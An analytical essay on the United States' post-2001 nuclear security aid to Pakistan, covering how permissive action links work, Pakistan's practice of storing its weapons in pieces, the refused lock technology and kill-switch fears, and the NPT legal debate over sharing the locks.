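# Pakistan and American nuclear weapon locks after 2001, and what the case implies for sharing AI assurance tools

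## How coded locks on nuclear weapons work, and how Pakistan held its weapons in 2001

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States spent roughly $100 million helping Pakistan protect its nuclear weapons against theft and terrorism. The money paid for training and security equipment, but not for permissive action links (PALs), the coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The administration of George W. Bush debated whether to share PALs and decided that American law prevented it. Pakistani officials suspected that an American device inside their warheads might contain a "kill switch", a hidden function that would let Washington disable the weapons. They accepted training but declined technology they thought intrusive. The programme was secret until November 2007, when the *New York Times* reported it on its front page. The *Columbia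 Journalism Review* (2007) reprinted the central passage, and the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn* reported the legal decision and the fear of a kill switch.

### What a permissive action link does

In a simple implosion weapon, a shell of high explosive surrounds a core of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Detonators spaced evenly around the shell must go off together so that the shock wave squeezes the core until it undergoes a nuclear explosion. The detonators need electrical power, which the weapon cannot deliver until a crew has armed it. A PAL acts on this arming stage.

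*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, defines a PAL as a device in or attached to a weapon system that prevents arming or launching until someone enters a prescribed code. The department's older manual, *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), specifies that the correct code enables the weapon's "prearming circuitry".

A crew member enters a number, either through a portable unit that plugs into the weapon or from the aircraft's cockpit, depending on the type of weapon. A coded receiver inside the weapon controls a switch in the arming circuit, which stays open until the receiver gets the right number. While the switch is open, nothing else the crew does will arm the weapon. The right number closes the switch and lets the crew go on with the remaining steps, but does not set off the weapon by itself. The code is separate from the order to fire,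 which gives the crew permission to use the weapon but not the physical ability. The aim, as the physicist Zia Mian puts it in *Commanding and Controlling Nuclear Weapons*, is that a unit holding a weapon "cannot (as opposed to may not)" use it without approval from above.

Six digits allow only a million different codes, so modern PALs also limit the number of attempts. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin notes in *The Prehistory of Public Key Cryptography* that the latest American types take six or twelve digits and disable the warhead after too many wrong entries. A disabled warhead has to go back to the factory.

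Other features protect against someone who bypasses the code and tampers with the weapon's internal parts. The Department of Defense describes an "active protection system", which senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them, and a "command disablement system", which lets a custodian disable a warhead manually and nonviolently. These systems are technically separate from the PAL, and the United States does not fit them to every weapon, but people often use "PAL" for the whole set. In *Managing the Danger from Pakistan's Nuclear Stockpile* (2010), the arms control scholar Jeffrey Lewis treats tamper resistance as the feature that distinguishes a modern PAL from a simpler coded switch.

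American designers developed this arrangement in stages. The earliest American weapons stayed in pieces until shortly before use, when someone inserted a key component by hand or by machine. The "sealed-pit" weapons of the later 1950s came complete, so the United States could keep them loaded on aircraft and missiles in Europe, ready to use within minutes. Some of those aircraft belonged to allies, and Mian mentions them standing on airstrips with armed American weapons aboard. At one German airfield, the only visible sign of American control was a young sentry with a carbine. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered PALs for the American weapons in Europe.

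According to Bellovin, the first PALs that American forces deployed were five-digit mechanical combination locks, which technicians added to existing weapons. Some blocked a space where a component had to go, others interrupted a circuit, and others only kept people away from the controls. Such locks will stop a crew that acts without orders, but they offer much less protection against someone who has the weapon for a long time, so the laboratories placed later PALs deep inside the warhead. On some weapons, a protective skin encloses the lock or the entire device, and breaking through it ruins the weapon. Replacing the early locks took decades. In 1974 the Secretary of Defense, James Schlesinger, learned that many short-range weapons still had no PAL, and in 1981 about half of the American weapons in Europe still relied on mechanical locks.

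The move from attached to built-in locks made the technology harder to share with another country. Someone fitting an attached lock needs to know which circuit or opening to block and perhaps not much more, but engineers have to design a built-in PAL together with the warhead. Feroz Khan argues in *Nuclear Security in Pakistan* that a country receiving American PALs would therefore have to reveal details of its own weapon design, and that no country shares such secrets. He is a retired Pakistani brigadier who worked in the organisation that runs the arsenal, so he also knows how Pakistan's government would have received that demand.

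### Negative and positive control

PALs are one form of use control, which the American Department of Energy's *Use Control* officially defines as systems, devices or procedures that allow timely authorised use of a nuclear explosive while precluding or delaying an unauthorised detonation. One such procedure is the two-person rule, under which nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. The 1996 manual also lists removing critical components and storing them securely elsewhere until an order to use the weapon arrives. This measure needs no electronics, and Pakistan relied heavily on it.

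The two halves of the Department of Energy's definition pull against each other. Specialists call the first half positive control, the assurance that a weapon will work when the proper authority orders its use, and the second half negative control, the assurance that nobody can use it otherwise. American insiders speak of the "always/never rule". Mian's view is that negative control is the stronger constraint in peacetime and that positive control describes how the system should behave in war. (American manuals also use "positive control" more loosely, for secure custody of a weapon, and a reader who moves between the two literatures can easily get them crossed.)

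Suppose a government puts PALs on its missiles and keeps all the codes at a headquarters in the capital. In peacetime this gives it very good negative control, because a rogue officer who steals a missile cannot use it. Then a war starts, the army moves the missiles into the countryside to hide them, and an enemy strike destroys the headquarters. Loyal crews now cannot use their missiles either, so the locks have eliminated positive control. Any government can foresee this. Mian, quoting earlier American work, expects strong pressure to hand out the codes when the weapons leave storage, after which the locks no longer prevent unauthorized use.

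American officers had similar worries when the locks were new, fearing malfunctions in a crisis and a loss of independence. It helped to win them over that locked weapons could be sent to more places, since Washington would still control their use. Fred Iklé, whom Mian describes as the "father" of PALs, had argued in the late 1950s that such devices could make higher states of alert politically acceptable. A lock makes each weapon harder to misuse, but leaders who trust the locks may be more willing to take weapons out of the bunker. Mian thinks the temptation to do this would be especially strong in South Asia, where a government might put its nuclear forces on alert to draw the United States into a crisis.

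A PAL also depends on keeping its codes secure, and even an experienced nuclear state can fail to do so. In December 1994, a lapse aboard an American airborne command post reportedly exposed the unlock codes for US strategic forces.

### Pakistan's weapons and who controlled them

Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, about two weeks after India. It then had warheads, missiles and aircraft, but no formal body to command them. The programme's papers had been kept in the Combat Development Directorate at the army's General Headquarters since July 1993, when the president and the prime minister both resigned after a power struggle. The directors of the weapons laboratories still had direct access to the president, the prime minister and the army chief. Feroz Khan (2012), in *Pakistan*, argues that this scattered authority allowed A. Q. Khan, the head of the enrichment laboratory, to run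 an illicit trade in nuclear technology so freely.

The Strategic Plans Division (SPD) replaced the directorate, though accounts of its founding differ slightly. Feroz Khan's 2012 paper dates it to December 1998, with Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai as its first head. Khan's *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2019) has it operating from early 1999. *Strategic Plans Division (SPD)*, a profile by NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear risks, includes its founding in a set of reforms between 1999 and 2001. The accounts probably differ because the office began work before it had a formal place in the state. It gained a legal basis through an ordinance in 2007 and an act of parliament in 2010.

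In April 1999 the army chief, General Pervez Musharraf, presented a plan for a National Command Authority (NCA) to the prime minister, Nawaz Sharif. Sharif approved it in principle but asked his foreign minister to examine it, because he feared that it would give the army an overarching role in national security. He had not settled the matter when Musharraf overthrew him in October 1999. Musharraf announced the NCA in February 2000. The NCA had two committees under the head of government, one for the use of nuclear weapons and one for their development, and the SPD served as its secretariat. Under the NCA, strategic commands in the army, navy and air force were to train the crews and look after the missiles and aircraft, while the NCA kept operational control.

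On paper this was a body of ministers and generals. In 2001 the real chain of command was shorter, since Musharraf ran both the government and the army, and an army general, Khalid Kidwai, ran the SPD. Kidwai led the SPD for its first 15 years, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *A Conversation with Gen. Khalid Kidwai* (2015). His staff examined the American offer in 2001, and he later vouched for the arsenal's safety to foreign audiences. This unusual continuity makes the facts harder to establish. Pakistan publishes almost nothing official on its nuclear forces, and the details that do emerge usually come from retired officials speaking for themselves, according to *Pakistan nuclear weapons, 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025). Kidwai and Feroz Khan, two of the most quoted, are well placed to know but have reason to present the system in a good light.

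### Weapons in pieces

The best outside evidence on storage is a 2001 US Defense Department report that, according to Lewis, described Pakistan's weapons as stored in "component form". Pakistani accounts agree. Feroz Khan describes a peacetime routine in which missile units train in their own garrisons while the SPD's security force guards the warheads at separate sites. Specialists call such weapons de-mated, meaning that the warheads are kept apart from the missiles or aircraft that would carry them.

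Pakistan also seems to have taken the warheads themselves apart and stored the cores of fissile material separately. Kristensen and colleagues quote Samar Mubarikmand, who led the team that carried out the 1998 tests, as saying in 2013 that a warhead was kept in three or four parts at three or four locations and put together "only at the eleventh hour". The distance between the parts is less clear. Kidwai once told a journalist that the weapons would be ready "in no time" whether yards or miles separated the parts. A separation of yards would still stop a lone thief, but it would do less to stop a group of insiders with access to all of one site.

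As negative control the practice has a great deal to recommend it. Anyone who breaks into a single store comes away without a working weapon, and the protection does not depend on a code or a circuit. It also limits what an American PAL could have added in ordinary times. Mian describes PALs as meant to hold even when a weapon is assembled, armed and mounted on its delivery system, and in peacetime Pakistan's weapons were in none of those conditions. A lock would have started to matter on the day Pakistan put them together. (Pakistani officials say that they have since installed coded controls of their own.)

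Such a day was easy to imagine because of India. Pakistan is long and narrow and shares its longer side with a much larger neighbour, so Indian aircraft and missiles can reach nearly all its bases and cities, some within minutes. In the 1980s India considered attacking the enrichment plant at Kahuta but dropped the idea. India's conventional forces are far bigger than Pakistan's, and Pakistani leaders have repeatedly given that imbalance as a main reason for having nuclear weapons. Pakistan's arsenal was also small in 2001, so a successful strike on a handful of bunkers could have destroyed much of its deterrent. In 1999 the US Defense Intelligence Agency expected Pakistan to have 60 to 80 warheads by 2020; Kristensen and colleagues now estimate about 170. The arsenal's main protections in 2001 were secrecy about where the weapons were and the ability to move them in time.

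Storing weapons in pieces protects them from theft but leaves them vulnerable to bombing, which becomes the more urgent concern in a crisis. Lewis writes that during the 1999 fighting over Kargil in Kashmir, the Clinton administration pressed Sharif to back down because it feared that Pakistan was preparing its arsenal for use. A second confrontation began within months of the September 2001 attacks and kept the Indian and Pakistani armies mobilised for ten months. Feroz Khan expects that if Indian forces were invading, Pakistan would probably put being able to use its weapons ahead of preventing their accidental or unauthorised use, and would scatter assembled weapons despite the added risk. Pakistani planners considering a foreign-made lock had that situation in mind, where a lock that failed to open would be a disaster.

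Nuclear security was not a prime concern while Pakistan was building its bomb in the 1980s and 1990s, and Western worries about stray weapons and smuggled material centred on the former Soviet Union. In the autumn of 2001, American officials grew alarmed at news that two retired Pakistani nuclear scientists, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood and Abdul Majeed, had met Osama bin Laden that summer.

A PAL could not have helped here, because both men had left the programme and the danger they posed lay in what they knew. A PAL stops a person who already has a complete weapon from arming it. The meeting did, however, focus concern on people inside the programme, and Feroz Khan calls collusion between insiders and outsiders probably the most dangerous threat that any nuclear state faces. Screening staff and counting material protect against that threat at least as well as a code does. By his account,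 after the September attacks the SPD set up reliability checks for its military and civilian personnel, began to monitor officials' movements, and introduced surprise inspections to compare what the plants produced with what they threw away.

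## What the United States gave Pakistan and what it did not

### From the 1998 tests to Powell's offer

Well before September 2001, American officials were arguing about whether they could help Pakistan guard its weapons. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and neither belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so neither was entitled to help that might advance its weapons programme. The debate over how much advice Washington could still give went on for years after the tests, according to *US helping protect N-assets* (2004), a Reuters dispatch printed in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. *Nuclear Threat Reduction Measures for India and Pakistan*, from the Congressional Research Service, describes suggestions ranging from "guards and gates" around nuclear sites to PALs on the weapons.

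The United States cut off military and financial aid to Pakistan over its nuclear weapons program in 1990, added sanctions after the 1998 tests, and lifted them only after the September 2001 attacks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pakistan's Nuclear Weapons* (2016). Grotto and Hammer, in *Nuclear Security Cooperation Between the United States and Pakistan*, a 2009 survey for a Washington think tank, write that a "Liaison Committee" of American and Pakistani scientists met in 2000, while the sanctions were still in force, to help Pakistan create secure command-and-control codes. In a 2004 report, NBC television placed the committee's work after September 2001. Grotto and Hammer relied on press reports and experts' accounts, which are not enough to establish that cooperation began under sanctions.

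On 30 September 2001 the *New York Times* cited two Pakistani officials who said that Americans had talked with their government about the security of its weapons and its two power reactors. They also said that Richard Armitage, the deputy secretary of state, had "discussed nuclear safeguards" with Pakistani officials in Washington. The Bush administration denied holding such talks, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Denies Talks With Pakistan on Nuclear Security* (2001).

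The denial lasted about a month. Secretary of State Colin Powell met Musharraf in Islamabad in mid-October, and on 31 October he told reporters that the United States would help "in any way we can" if Musharraf wanted technical assistance. Wagner's *U.S. Offers Nuclear Security Assistance to Pakistan*, written at the end of that year, identifies this as the first official American acknowledgement of the talks. The next day Pakistan's foreign minister, Abdul Sattar, said that Powell had proposed "to train Pakistanis in America on the safeguarding of nuclear installations", as quoted in Fox News' *U.S. Helps Pakistan Secure Nukes*. When a reporter asked whether Pakistan had accepted, Sattar replied, "Who would refuse?" Dawn reported that Pakistan had accepted.

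Powell's public offer was training and an open-ended promise of technical help. Neither man mentioned a warhead lock in his quoted remarks, and neither government released details.

A Pakistani official told Wagner that Washington had also offered to help protect the nuclear facilities physically and that Islamabad had refused. According to Khan's fuller Pakistani account from 2009, the SPD examined Powell's offer carefully, accepted the training, and declined the technology transfers, which it thought intrusive or likely to compromise the programme's secrecy.

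American officials were calm in public. Powell said in November that he did not "see any risk" of Pakistan losing control of its weapons. The *Washington Post* meanwhile reported that the Pakistani military had begun moving critical components within two days of the attacks, partly to get them away from air bases that American forces might use against Afghanistan. The reported move began a month before Powell arrived to offer help in protecting the weapons. Pakistan's embassy said the story had "no basis". Grotto and Hammer instead write that Armitage pressed Musharraf to move the warheads to safer places.

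### What the money bought

The Departments of State and Energy designed the programme that followed, and the administration hid its cost in secret portions of the federal budget. David Sanger and William Broad disclosed the programme in the *New York Times* on 18 November 2007, in "U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms". They reported that it had cost almost $100 million over six years, or around $17 million a year. The Reuters summary of their article, *U.S. helps Pakistan protect nuclear arms*, compares that total with some $10 billion in known American aid to Pakistan over the same period.

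The programme's designers drew heavily on American work in Russia and other former Soviet states. Finlay and Rojansky, two Washington analysts who wrote about the programme in late 2009, credit that earlier work with eliminating more than 7,000 warheads and 387 tonnes of highly enriched uranium. The Americans borrowed only the security measures for Pakistan, which intended to keep and enlarge its arsenal.

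Much of the money paid for physical safeguards: fencing, surveillance systems, and equipment to track nuclear material that might leave a secure area. Lewis adds intrusion detectors, portal monitors (which check for radioactive material as people or vehicles pass through a gate) and equipment for keeping account of material. Grotto and Hammer add identification systems. A week before the *Times* article, the *Washington Post* had described "tens of millions of dollars worth of equipment" of this kind, according to Foreign Policy In Focus' *How Not to Handle Nuclear Security*. Lewis calls the public descriptions fragmentary, and they do not show how much was spent on fences and how much on classrooms.

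Helicopters and night-vision goggles appear on most versions of the list, but they are its most doubtful entries because the United States was also giving them to Pakistan openly. An American embassy statement that Lewis quotes lists ten Mi-17 helicopters and hundreds of night-vision goggles among the aid delivered, and Lewis cannot tell whether the $100 million includes equipment of that sort. Finlay and Rojansky's total of "more than" $100 million, appropriated between 2001 and 2007, has a similar problem. It includes work against nuclear smuggling, which Grotto and Hammer treat partly as a separate effort, with its own radiation monitors at Port Qasim in Karachi. The figure is a fair guide to the programme's size but should not be relied on for much more than that.

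Both governments acknowledge the training. Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, did most of it. Lewis writes, without giving a source for the number, that Sandia had trained about 200 Pakistanis by 2010, who then went home and trained others. The Americans also helped Pakistan set up reliability checks on staff, which the Pakistanis adapted. Comparable American aid to Russia had included polygraphs and test kits for drugs and alcohol, whereas Pakistan's checks paid less attention to drinking and more to personal finances and religious attitudes. Feroz Khan thinks Pakistan's system for accounting for nuclear material also came from this kind of training, "possibly modeled" on the procedures of the American laboratories.

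The United States was paying for a training centre inside Pakistan, which was the slowest part of the programme. Dawn, summarising Sanger and Broad, noted that the centre should have been running in 2007 but was still under construction. A former official in the programme told the *Times*, "Everything has taken far longer than it should." Lewis found that the centre was not yet operational in November 2010. By 2016 Pakistan was citing a Centre of Excellence on Nuclear Security with courses on physical protection, material accounting and staff reliability, although the Congressional Research Service does not connect it with the American money.

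### Where the equipment went

Lewis lists three conditions that Pakistan set for delivery, citing Mark Fitzpatrick, who edited a study of Pakistan's nuclear trade for the International Institute for Strategic Studies in London. Pakistan would accept no intrusion that it considered unwarranted, it would choose the technologies, and the SPD would be the end-user, meaning the body that takes final delivery of exported goods. The SPD decided where to install each detector it received, and the Americans did not learn where that was.

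AFP, the French news agency, reported further details from the *Times* article. American experts were still barred from the sites where Pakistan kept its warheads and missiles. Musharraf's government would not tell Washington how or where it was using the equipment. The Americans also knew little about the laboratories that produced weapons-grade uranium, including the one named after A. Q. Khan, the source of the illicit trade that had worried them most.

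This made it hard for Washington to judge the results. "You are never sure what you really accomplished," the same former official told the *Times*. Rolf Mowatt-Larssen, a former head of intelligence at the Department of Energy, said in 2009 that there was "not a lot of transparency" into how Pakistan spent the funds, but still called them "money well spent". American officials told Sanger and Broad that they accepted Pakistan's assurances that security had greatly improved, so Washington's praise is partly based on what Islamabad told it.

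Pakistani statements about access conflict too. In 2009, after leaving office, Musharraf told a journalist that Pakistan had given State Department experts "insight into the command and control" of the arsenal and its on-site security procedures. That November, General Tariq Majid, chairman of Pakistan's Joint Chiefs of Staff Committee, said there was "absolutely no question" of giving any foreigner sensitive information about it. Both men may have been telling the truth as they saw it, since an official can explain how a bunker is guarded without saying where it is.

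### How the secret came out

The secret began to leak almost four years before the *Times* printed it. In February 2004 NBC reported that American experts had spent millions of dollars since the September 2001 attacks to safeguard more than 40 Pakistani weapons. It said the experts met every two months and were helping Pakistan develop "secret authorization codes". An unnamed senior American official told Reuters that the two countries had discussed how Pakistan safeguarded its nuclear material, but that American law and the NPT prevented "any direct involvement" with the weapons.

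Pakistan's foreign ministry spokesman said that "no foreign cooperation is involved," and the military's spokesman denied that officials of the two countries had been in contact about the matter, according to Dawn's *Outside help in protecting N-assets denied* (2004). In 2001 the roles had been reversed, with Pakistanis disclosing the talks and Americans denying them.

In February 2006 the journalist Steve Coll described the programme in the *New Yorker*, including the Kevlar blankets and high-grade fencing on offer. The *Times* still published nothing. Its reporters had known parts of the story for more than three years, but the paper had agreed to wait after the Bush administration argued that disclosure could damage the effort to secure the weapons. Clint Hendler, in CJR's *The Times's Three-Year Silence on Pakistan's Nukes* (2007), finds the delay increasingly odd, since NBC and the *New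 Yorker* had already published the main points, and he objects that it kept *Times* readers out of an ongoing legal argument. He suggests the White House may have made its request before the 2004 presidential election, when the paper was also holding back a story on warrantless wiretapping. But he accepts that publicity could have hurt Musharraf, who faced strong anti-American opposition at home.

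By November 2007 there was less secrecy left to protect. The Pakistani press had discussed the programme, and Kidwai had publicly acknowledged "international" help. Musharraf had also declared a state of emergency two weeks before the article appeared. The *Times* told the White House that it was reopening the subject, and the White House withdrew its request but still refused to discuss the details.

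Pakistan responded the next day, contradicting its flat denial of 2004. The Foreign Office complained of a "distorted and exaggerated picture" but confirmed that the two countries had been cooperating on "rudimentary training and ideas to strengthen security and surveillance". It also admitted to receiving basic equipment for tracing nuclear material, which it said Pakistan needed to stop smuggling through ports and other exit points, according to Dawn's *N-weapons security report distorted* (2007). Armitage, by then out of office, supported the American account on the record the same month, saying in an interview that the United States had spent "considerable time" working with the Pakistani military on the security of its nuclear weapons.

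The two governments still give different accounts of where the equipment went. American officials said it protected warheads and laboratories, while Pakistan's Foreign Office said it was used to monitor exits. A year later Air Commodore Khalid Banuri, a Pakistani officer, also mentioned only "some rudimentary equipment and some training", and called American access to the weapons facilities a red line. Washington had an interest in showing that its money had made the bombs safer, and Islamabad in showing that it did not depend on foreigners. Only the SPD knew where it had put the detectors, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right.

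Sanger and Broad also reported talk of a second phase, with more equipment, helicopters and safety devices. It is unclear what became of it. Grotto and Hammer write that the whole programme is believed to have ended in 2007, but they also note reports of new talks in May 2009 about destroying radioactive materials and shipping highly enriched uranium to the United States. Pakistan denied that the talks took place. Feroz Khan asked Banuri about the *Boston Globe* article that reported them, and calls its claim of a secret joint strategy baseless.

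Some spending probably continued after 2007. An American official quoted in a paper from IDSA, an Indian defence institute, said that the United States had "invested fairly significantly over the last three years" in improving the weapons' security. The remark seems to date from 2009, but it does not show that anyone approved a second phase. In November 2009 a Pakistani official said that his country would "pick and choose" its security measures and accept only those that were "non-intrusive".

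### Who turned down the locks

The fences, detectors and courses all concerned the weapons' surroundings or the people who handled them. The two most cited accounts seem at first to disagree about devices inside the warheads.

Sanger and Broad begin with the administration's decision that the law barred it from sharing PALs. They report that some officials also worried that Pakistan might learn too much about American weapons. Pakistani suspicion of a kill switch comes second in their account. Feroz Khan begins with the SPD, which sorted through Powell's offer and turned down the technology. He adds that Pakistan has accepted no further American assistance since then, "especially" PALs. A reader who knew only Khan's passage could easily conclude that Powell had offered PALs and Pakistan had refused them.

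The United States decided not to share its locks, and Pakistan decided not to accept technology it considered intrusive. Neither account describes an American official offering Pakistan a PAL, and Khan names American export law as the first obstacle to a transfer. Each government could have decided without knowing the other's decision, and the two accounts do not show which came first.

The American and Pakistani accounts are each stronger on their own side. Sanger and Broad relied on unnamed current and former senior American officials, who were well placed to know what their own administration had decided but reported Pakistani suspicions at second hand. Khan knew how the SPD thought, but he was an outsider to the argument in Washington. He was also writing eight years after the event, and his note on American training cites a briefing by the SPD itself. Both accounts present their own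 side somewhat favorably, the Americans as law-abiding and the Pakistanis as independent. None of this is a reason to reject either account of its own side's decision.

The best contemporary evidence of a Pakistani refusal is that in 2001 Pakistan rejected help with protecting its nuclear facilities. Within a few years it was accepting American fencing and detectors, most likely because the terms had changed. Pakistan could take delivery through the SPD without letting American engineers into the facilities. That arrangement would be much harder to make for a lock that engineers have to build into a warhead.

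### Whether Americans shared the idea of a lock

Several reports suggest that American experts did some concept sharing with Pakistan. In concept sharing, one state explains in general terms how a safeguard works so that another can build its own, without supplying hardware or designs.

The most specific evidence comes from Robert Windrem, the NBC producer behind the 2004 report. He told Hendler that several American and Pakistani sources had described "table top" discussions between the two countries on the mechanics and logic of PALs, and that a former very senior CIA official had confirmed the assistance to him two days before the *Times* article appeared. Windrem had gone further in print on 6 November 2007, writing that in 2003 the United States "secretly provided technology and training" so that Pakistani scientists could develop PALs. He dismissed the distinction between discussing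 PALs and providing the technology as "basically a semantic argument", arguing that a country able to build a bomb can easily build a PAL, but the distinction mattered to American lawyers.

Other reports are vaguer than they look. NBC's "secret authorization codes" could mean numbers that unlock a warhead, which is how Hendler reads the phrase, or codes that let a crew check whether an order is genuine. Sanger and Broad wrote that the United States "has shared ideas—but not technologies" about safeguards of this kind, but Hendler points out that the passage leaves both the country and the period unclear. The Congressional Research Service and Finlay and Rojansky both describe American help as including "technical measures to prevent unauthorized or accidental use" of the weapons. Their wording is nearly identical, so they probably relied on a common source and should count as one piece of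 evidence.

However, the American official in 2004 ruled out direct involvement with the weapons, and former Pakistani officers maintain that Pakistan developed its coded locks without American assistance. The officers may well be right about the hardware even if Windrem is right about the conversations. The two countries seem likely to have discussed in general terms how a PAL works, though the evidence for this comes mainly from one producer's unnamed sources. The evidence that an American device or design reached Pakistan is much weaker.

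### The kill switch and the beacon

Writers on the case sometimes say that Pakistan feared American devices would reveal the location of its weapons to Washington, as well as fearing a kill switch. Sanger and Broad's article is a clear source for the kill switch fear, which it describes as a suspicion about technology inside the warheads.

The evidence for the second, a hidden locating beacon, is thinner. Neither AFP's nor *Dawn*'s summary of the article mentions one. The closest contemporary statement came from a South Asian diplomat, who told Wagner in 2001 that Pakistanis would widely see American technology at their nuclear facilities as a means to "track and monitor" the programme. Wagner does not give the diplomat's name or nationality, and the remark was a prediction about Pakistani opinion. It also concerned equipment at fixed sites, where the worry would be about what the Americans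 could observe there. A transmitter hidden in a warhead would be more alarming, because Pakistan was counting on being able to move its weapons before anyone found them.

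## The argument in Washington over sharing the locks

American officials disagreed about whether to supply Pakistan with nuclear weapon locks. *U.S. Secretly Aids Pakistan in Guarding Nuclear Arms* (Sanger and Broad, 2007) reports at least two rounds of debate, one right after Pakistan's 1998 tests and another after the attacks of September 2001. Both times, nuclear scientists in the government wanted to share security techniques, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that the NPT and American law forbade it.

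### The case for helping

Of the scientists who favored sharing the locks, Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, wanted to share them most widely. "Anybody who joins the club should be helped to get this," he told Sanger and Broad in 2007, naming India, Pakistan, China and Iran. He called the lawyers' objection that the technology is classified "nonsense".

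Agnew reasoned that an unauthorised nuclear explosion would be a catastrophe whoever had built the bomb, and that a lock makes one less likely without making the bomb more powerful. How a country got its weapons, or whether Washington likes its government, therefore has no bearing on whether it should have locks. Iran had no nuclear weapons at the time, so he evidently meant the rule to cover future nuclear states too. He assumed that new nuclear states would want the help, but according to the Congressional Research Service, even proposals to share PALs between the United States and Britain reportedly met with little interest.

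The published case for sharing the locks is older than Pakistan's 1998 tests. Lewis (2007), in *No PALs For Paks*, a blog post prompted by the *Times* disclosure, names two articles as the best arguments for sharing. Dan Caldwell's 1987 article in *Survival* described the locks and proposed sharing them, while American presidents were still certifying to Congress that Pakistan had no nuclear explosive device. Gregory Giles's "Safeguarding Undeclared Nuclear Arsenals" appeared in the *Washington Quarterly* in 1993, after the certifications had stopped. Sharing was difficult in those years partly because, as the word "undeclared" suggests, a government could hardly ask for a lock on a bomb it denied having. The 1998 tests removed that difficulty for India and Pakistan.

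Military officers also took up the idea in the mid-1990s, after Congress told the armed forces' colleges to study proliferation. Collins, Durham-Ruiz and colleagues (1995), at the Air Force's staff college, argued in *Safety, Security, and Stability* that the United States should end its refusal to help new nuclear states control their weapons. They wrote that the NPT could not stop every determined government, and that a state that had to relearn the lessons of the Cold War alone might be less lucky than the superpowers were. They listed dozens of possible measures, including some that need no secret technology, such as staff screening and a rule against anyone being alone with a weapon, and some that do, such as codes and devices for disabling a warhead.

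In *Proliferation Management in the Third Nuclear Age* (1996), Frketic, Harrison and colleagues, four officers on a fellowship at Harvard, wanted to shorten what they called a new state's "nuclear adolescence". Their most alarming example is the crash of an American aircraft at Greensboro, North Carolina, which by their account triggered five of the six devices needed for a nuclear explosion. The crash is a good argument for sharing safety engineering but a poor one for sharing PALs, because PALs stop people from using a weapon without authorization, and nobody at Greensboro was trying to use one.

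Both groups of officers strongly favoured helping, but they also expected the United States to gain from it. Frketic and colleagues hoped that the help would give Washington leverage to slow or reverse the recipient's programme, and Collins and colleagues included "influence and intelligence" among their reasons for helping. These papers would have largely confirmed a Pakistani planner's suspicions of American motives.

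Todd Sechser, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment, made a more modest proposal in Defense News' *Pakistan Coup Underscores Nuclear Dimension* (1999), a month after Musharraf seized power. He suggested that the United States consider declassifying early versions of its safety mechanisms so that India and Pakistan could use them. He did not expect either country to build such devices unprompted, and quoted an Indian author who thought India could hardly afford the West's elaborate command systems. He also warned that rival factions in a struggle for power could rush to seize the warheads, which might lead to an accident or a theft.

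Sechser also thought that American help could have strengthened civilian control. That April, a Pakistani newspaper had reported that the prime minister had final authority to launch, which Sechser considered "merely symbolic" without coded locks. He probably expected too much from the locks. Anyone who has the codes can unlock a PAL, and when the army took over the whole government in October 1999, the codes would have gone to Musharraf. Locks do more against a single disloyal unit, or when only one of several factions has the codes.

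After 2001, many nuclear experts in the US government favoured offering PALs because they considered Pakistan's arsenal among the world's most vulnerable to terrorists. Later events gave this view some support. *PALs for Pals* (McDermott 2009), a student journal article, cites a Harvard study that found that serving Pakistani officers working with al-Qaeda came close to assassinating Musharraf at least twice. If terrorists could recruit from the forces protecting the president, they might also recruit from those protecting the warheads. Two American intelligence assessments in November 2007 nevertheless judged the arsenal safe under the conditions of the time. The strongest argument for a lock concerned what might happen if those conditions changed.

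### What the treaty and the statutes forbid

Under Article IX of the NPT, a nuclear-weapon state is one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. China had done so in 1964, so it counted as one even though it stayed outside the treaty until 1992. Pakistan first tested in 1998, so it is legally a non-nuclear-weapon state however many warheads it has. Signing the treaty would not have changed this, although McDermott attributes Pakistan's status to its never having signed.

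Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the nuclear-weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices, or control over them, to anyone. This ban probably does not cover a lock, which is not an explosive device, and a lock on a Pakistani warhead gives Pakistan no control over an American one. When the negotiators discussed "control", they were thinking mainly of NATO allies and the American weapons based in Europe. The rest of the article is harder to reconcile with sharing locks, because the nuclear-weapon states also promise "not in any way to assist, encourage or induce" a non-nuclear-weapon state to "manufacture or otherwise acquire" such weapons, or to gain control over them.

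The lawyers' reasoning would apply to a PAL roughly as follows. The treaty counts Pakistan as a non-nuclear-weapon state, and the words "in any way" make no exception for well-meant help. According to the Congressional Research Service, the negotiators intended "manufacture" to cover the whole process of getting a weapon. A modern PAL is part of the warhead it protects, so an American who helps a Pakistani engineer fit one is helping to make a Pakistani warhead. Only the United States would breach the treaty, because the duty not to receive such help binds only members, and Pakistan is not one.

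Giles's answer, as McDermott reports it, is that such help would violate at most the "spirit" of the treaty. Sechser similarly wrote that, according to legal scholars, the NPT does not expressly forbid helping to safeguard existing weapons. The wording gives this reading some support, since a country cannot manufacture or acquire a warhead it already has, and adding a lock to that warhead does not enlarge the arsenal. But Pakistan was still building warheads, and a lock designed into a new warhead is much harder to separate from its manufacture. The reading is therefore strongest for old-fashioned locks attached to existing weapons and weakest for the built-in PALs that offer real protection against a thief who has plenty of time.

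Past American help to France and Russia does not settle the question, because both countries tested before 1967 and the ban on assisting non-nuclear-weapon states never applied to them. McDermott nonetheless treats the French case as a legal precedent. She also argues that Congress could override the treaty by passing a new law. A later statute can displace a treaty in American courts, but it does not release the United States from its promise to the other members, many of which agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return.

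The Congressional Research Service wrote in 2005 that the State Department had not published a legal view on what would violate Article I, so it is hard to know how strictly the government read it. Legal advisers worked from precedents in domestic law and were more likely to object the closer the help came to the weapons. Nobody applies the treaty so broadly that it rules out food aid, even though such aid frees money that the recipient government can spend on bombs.

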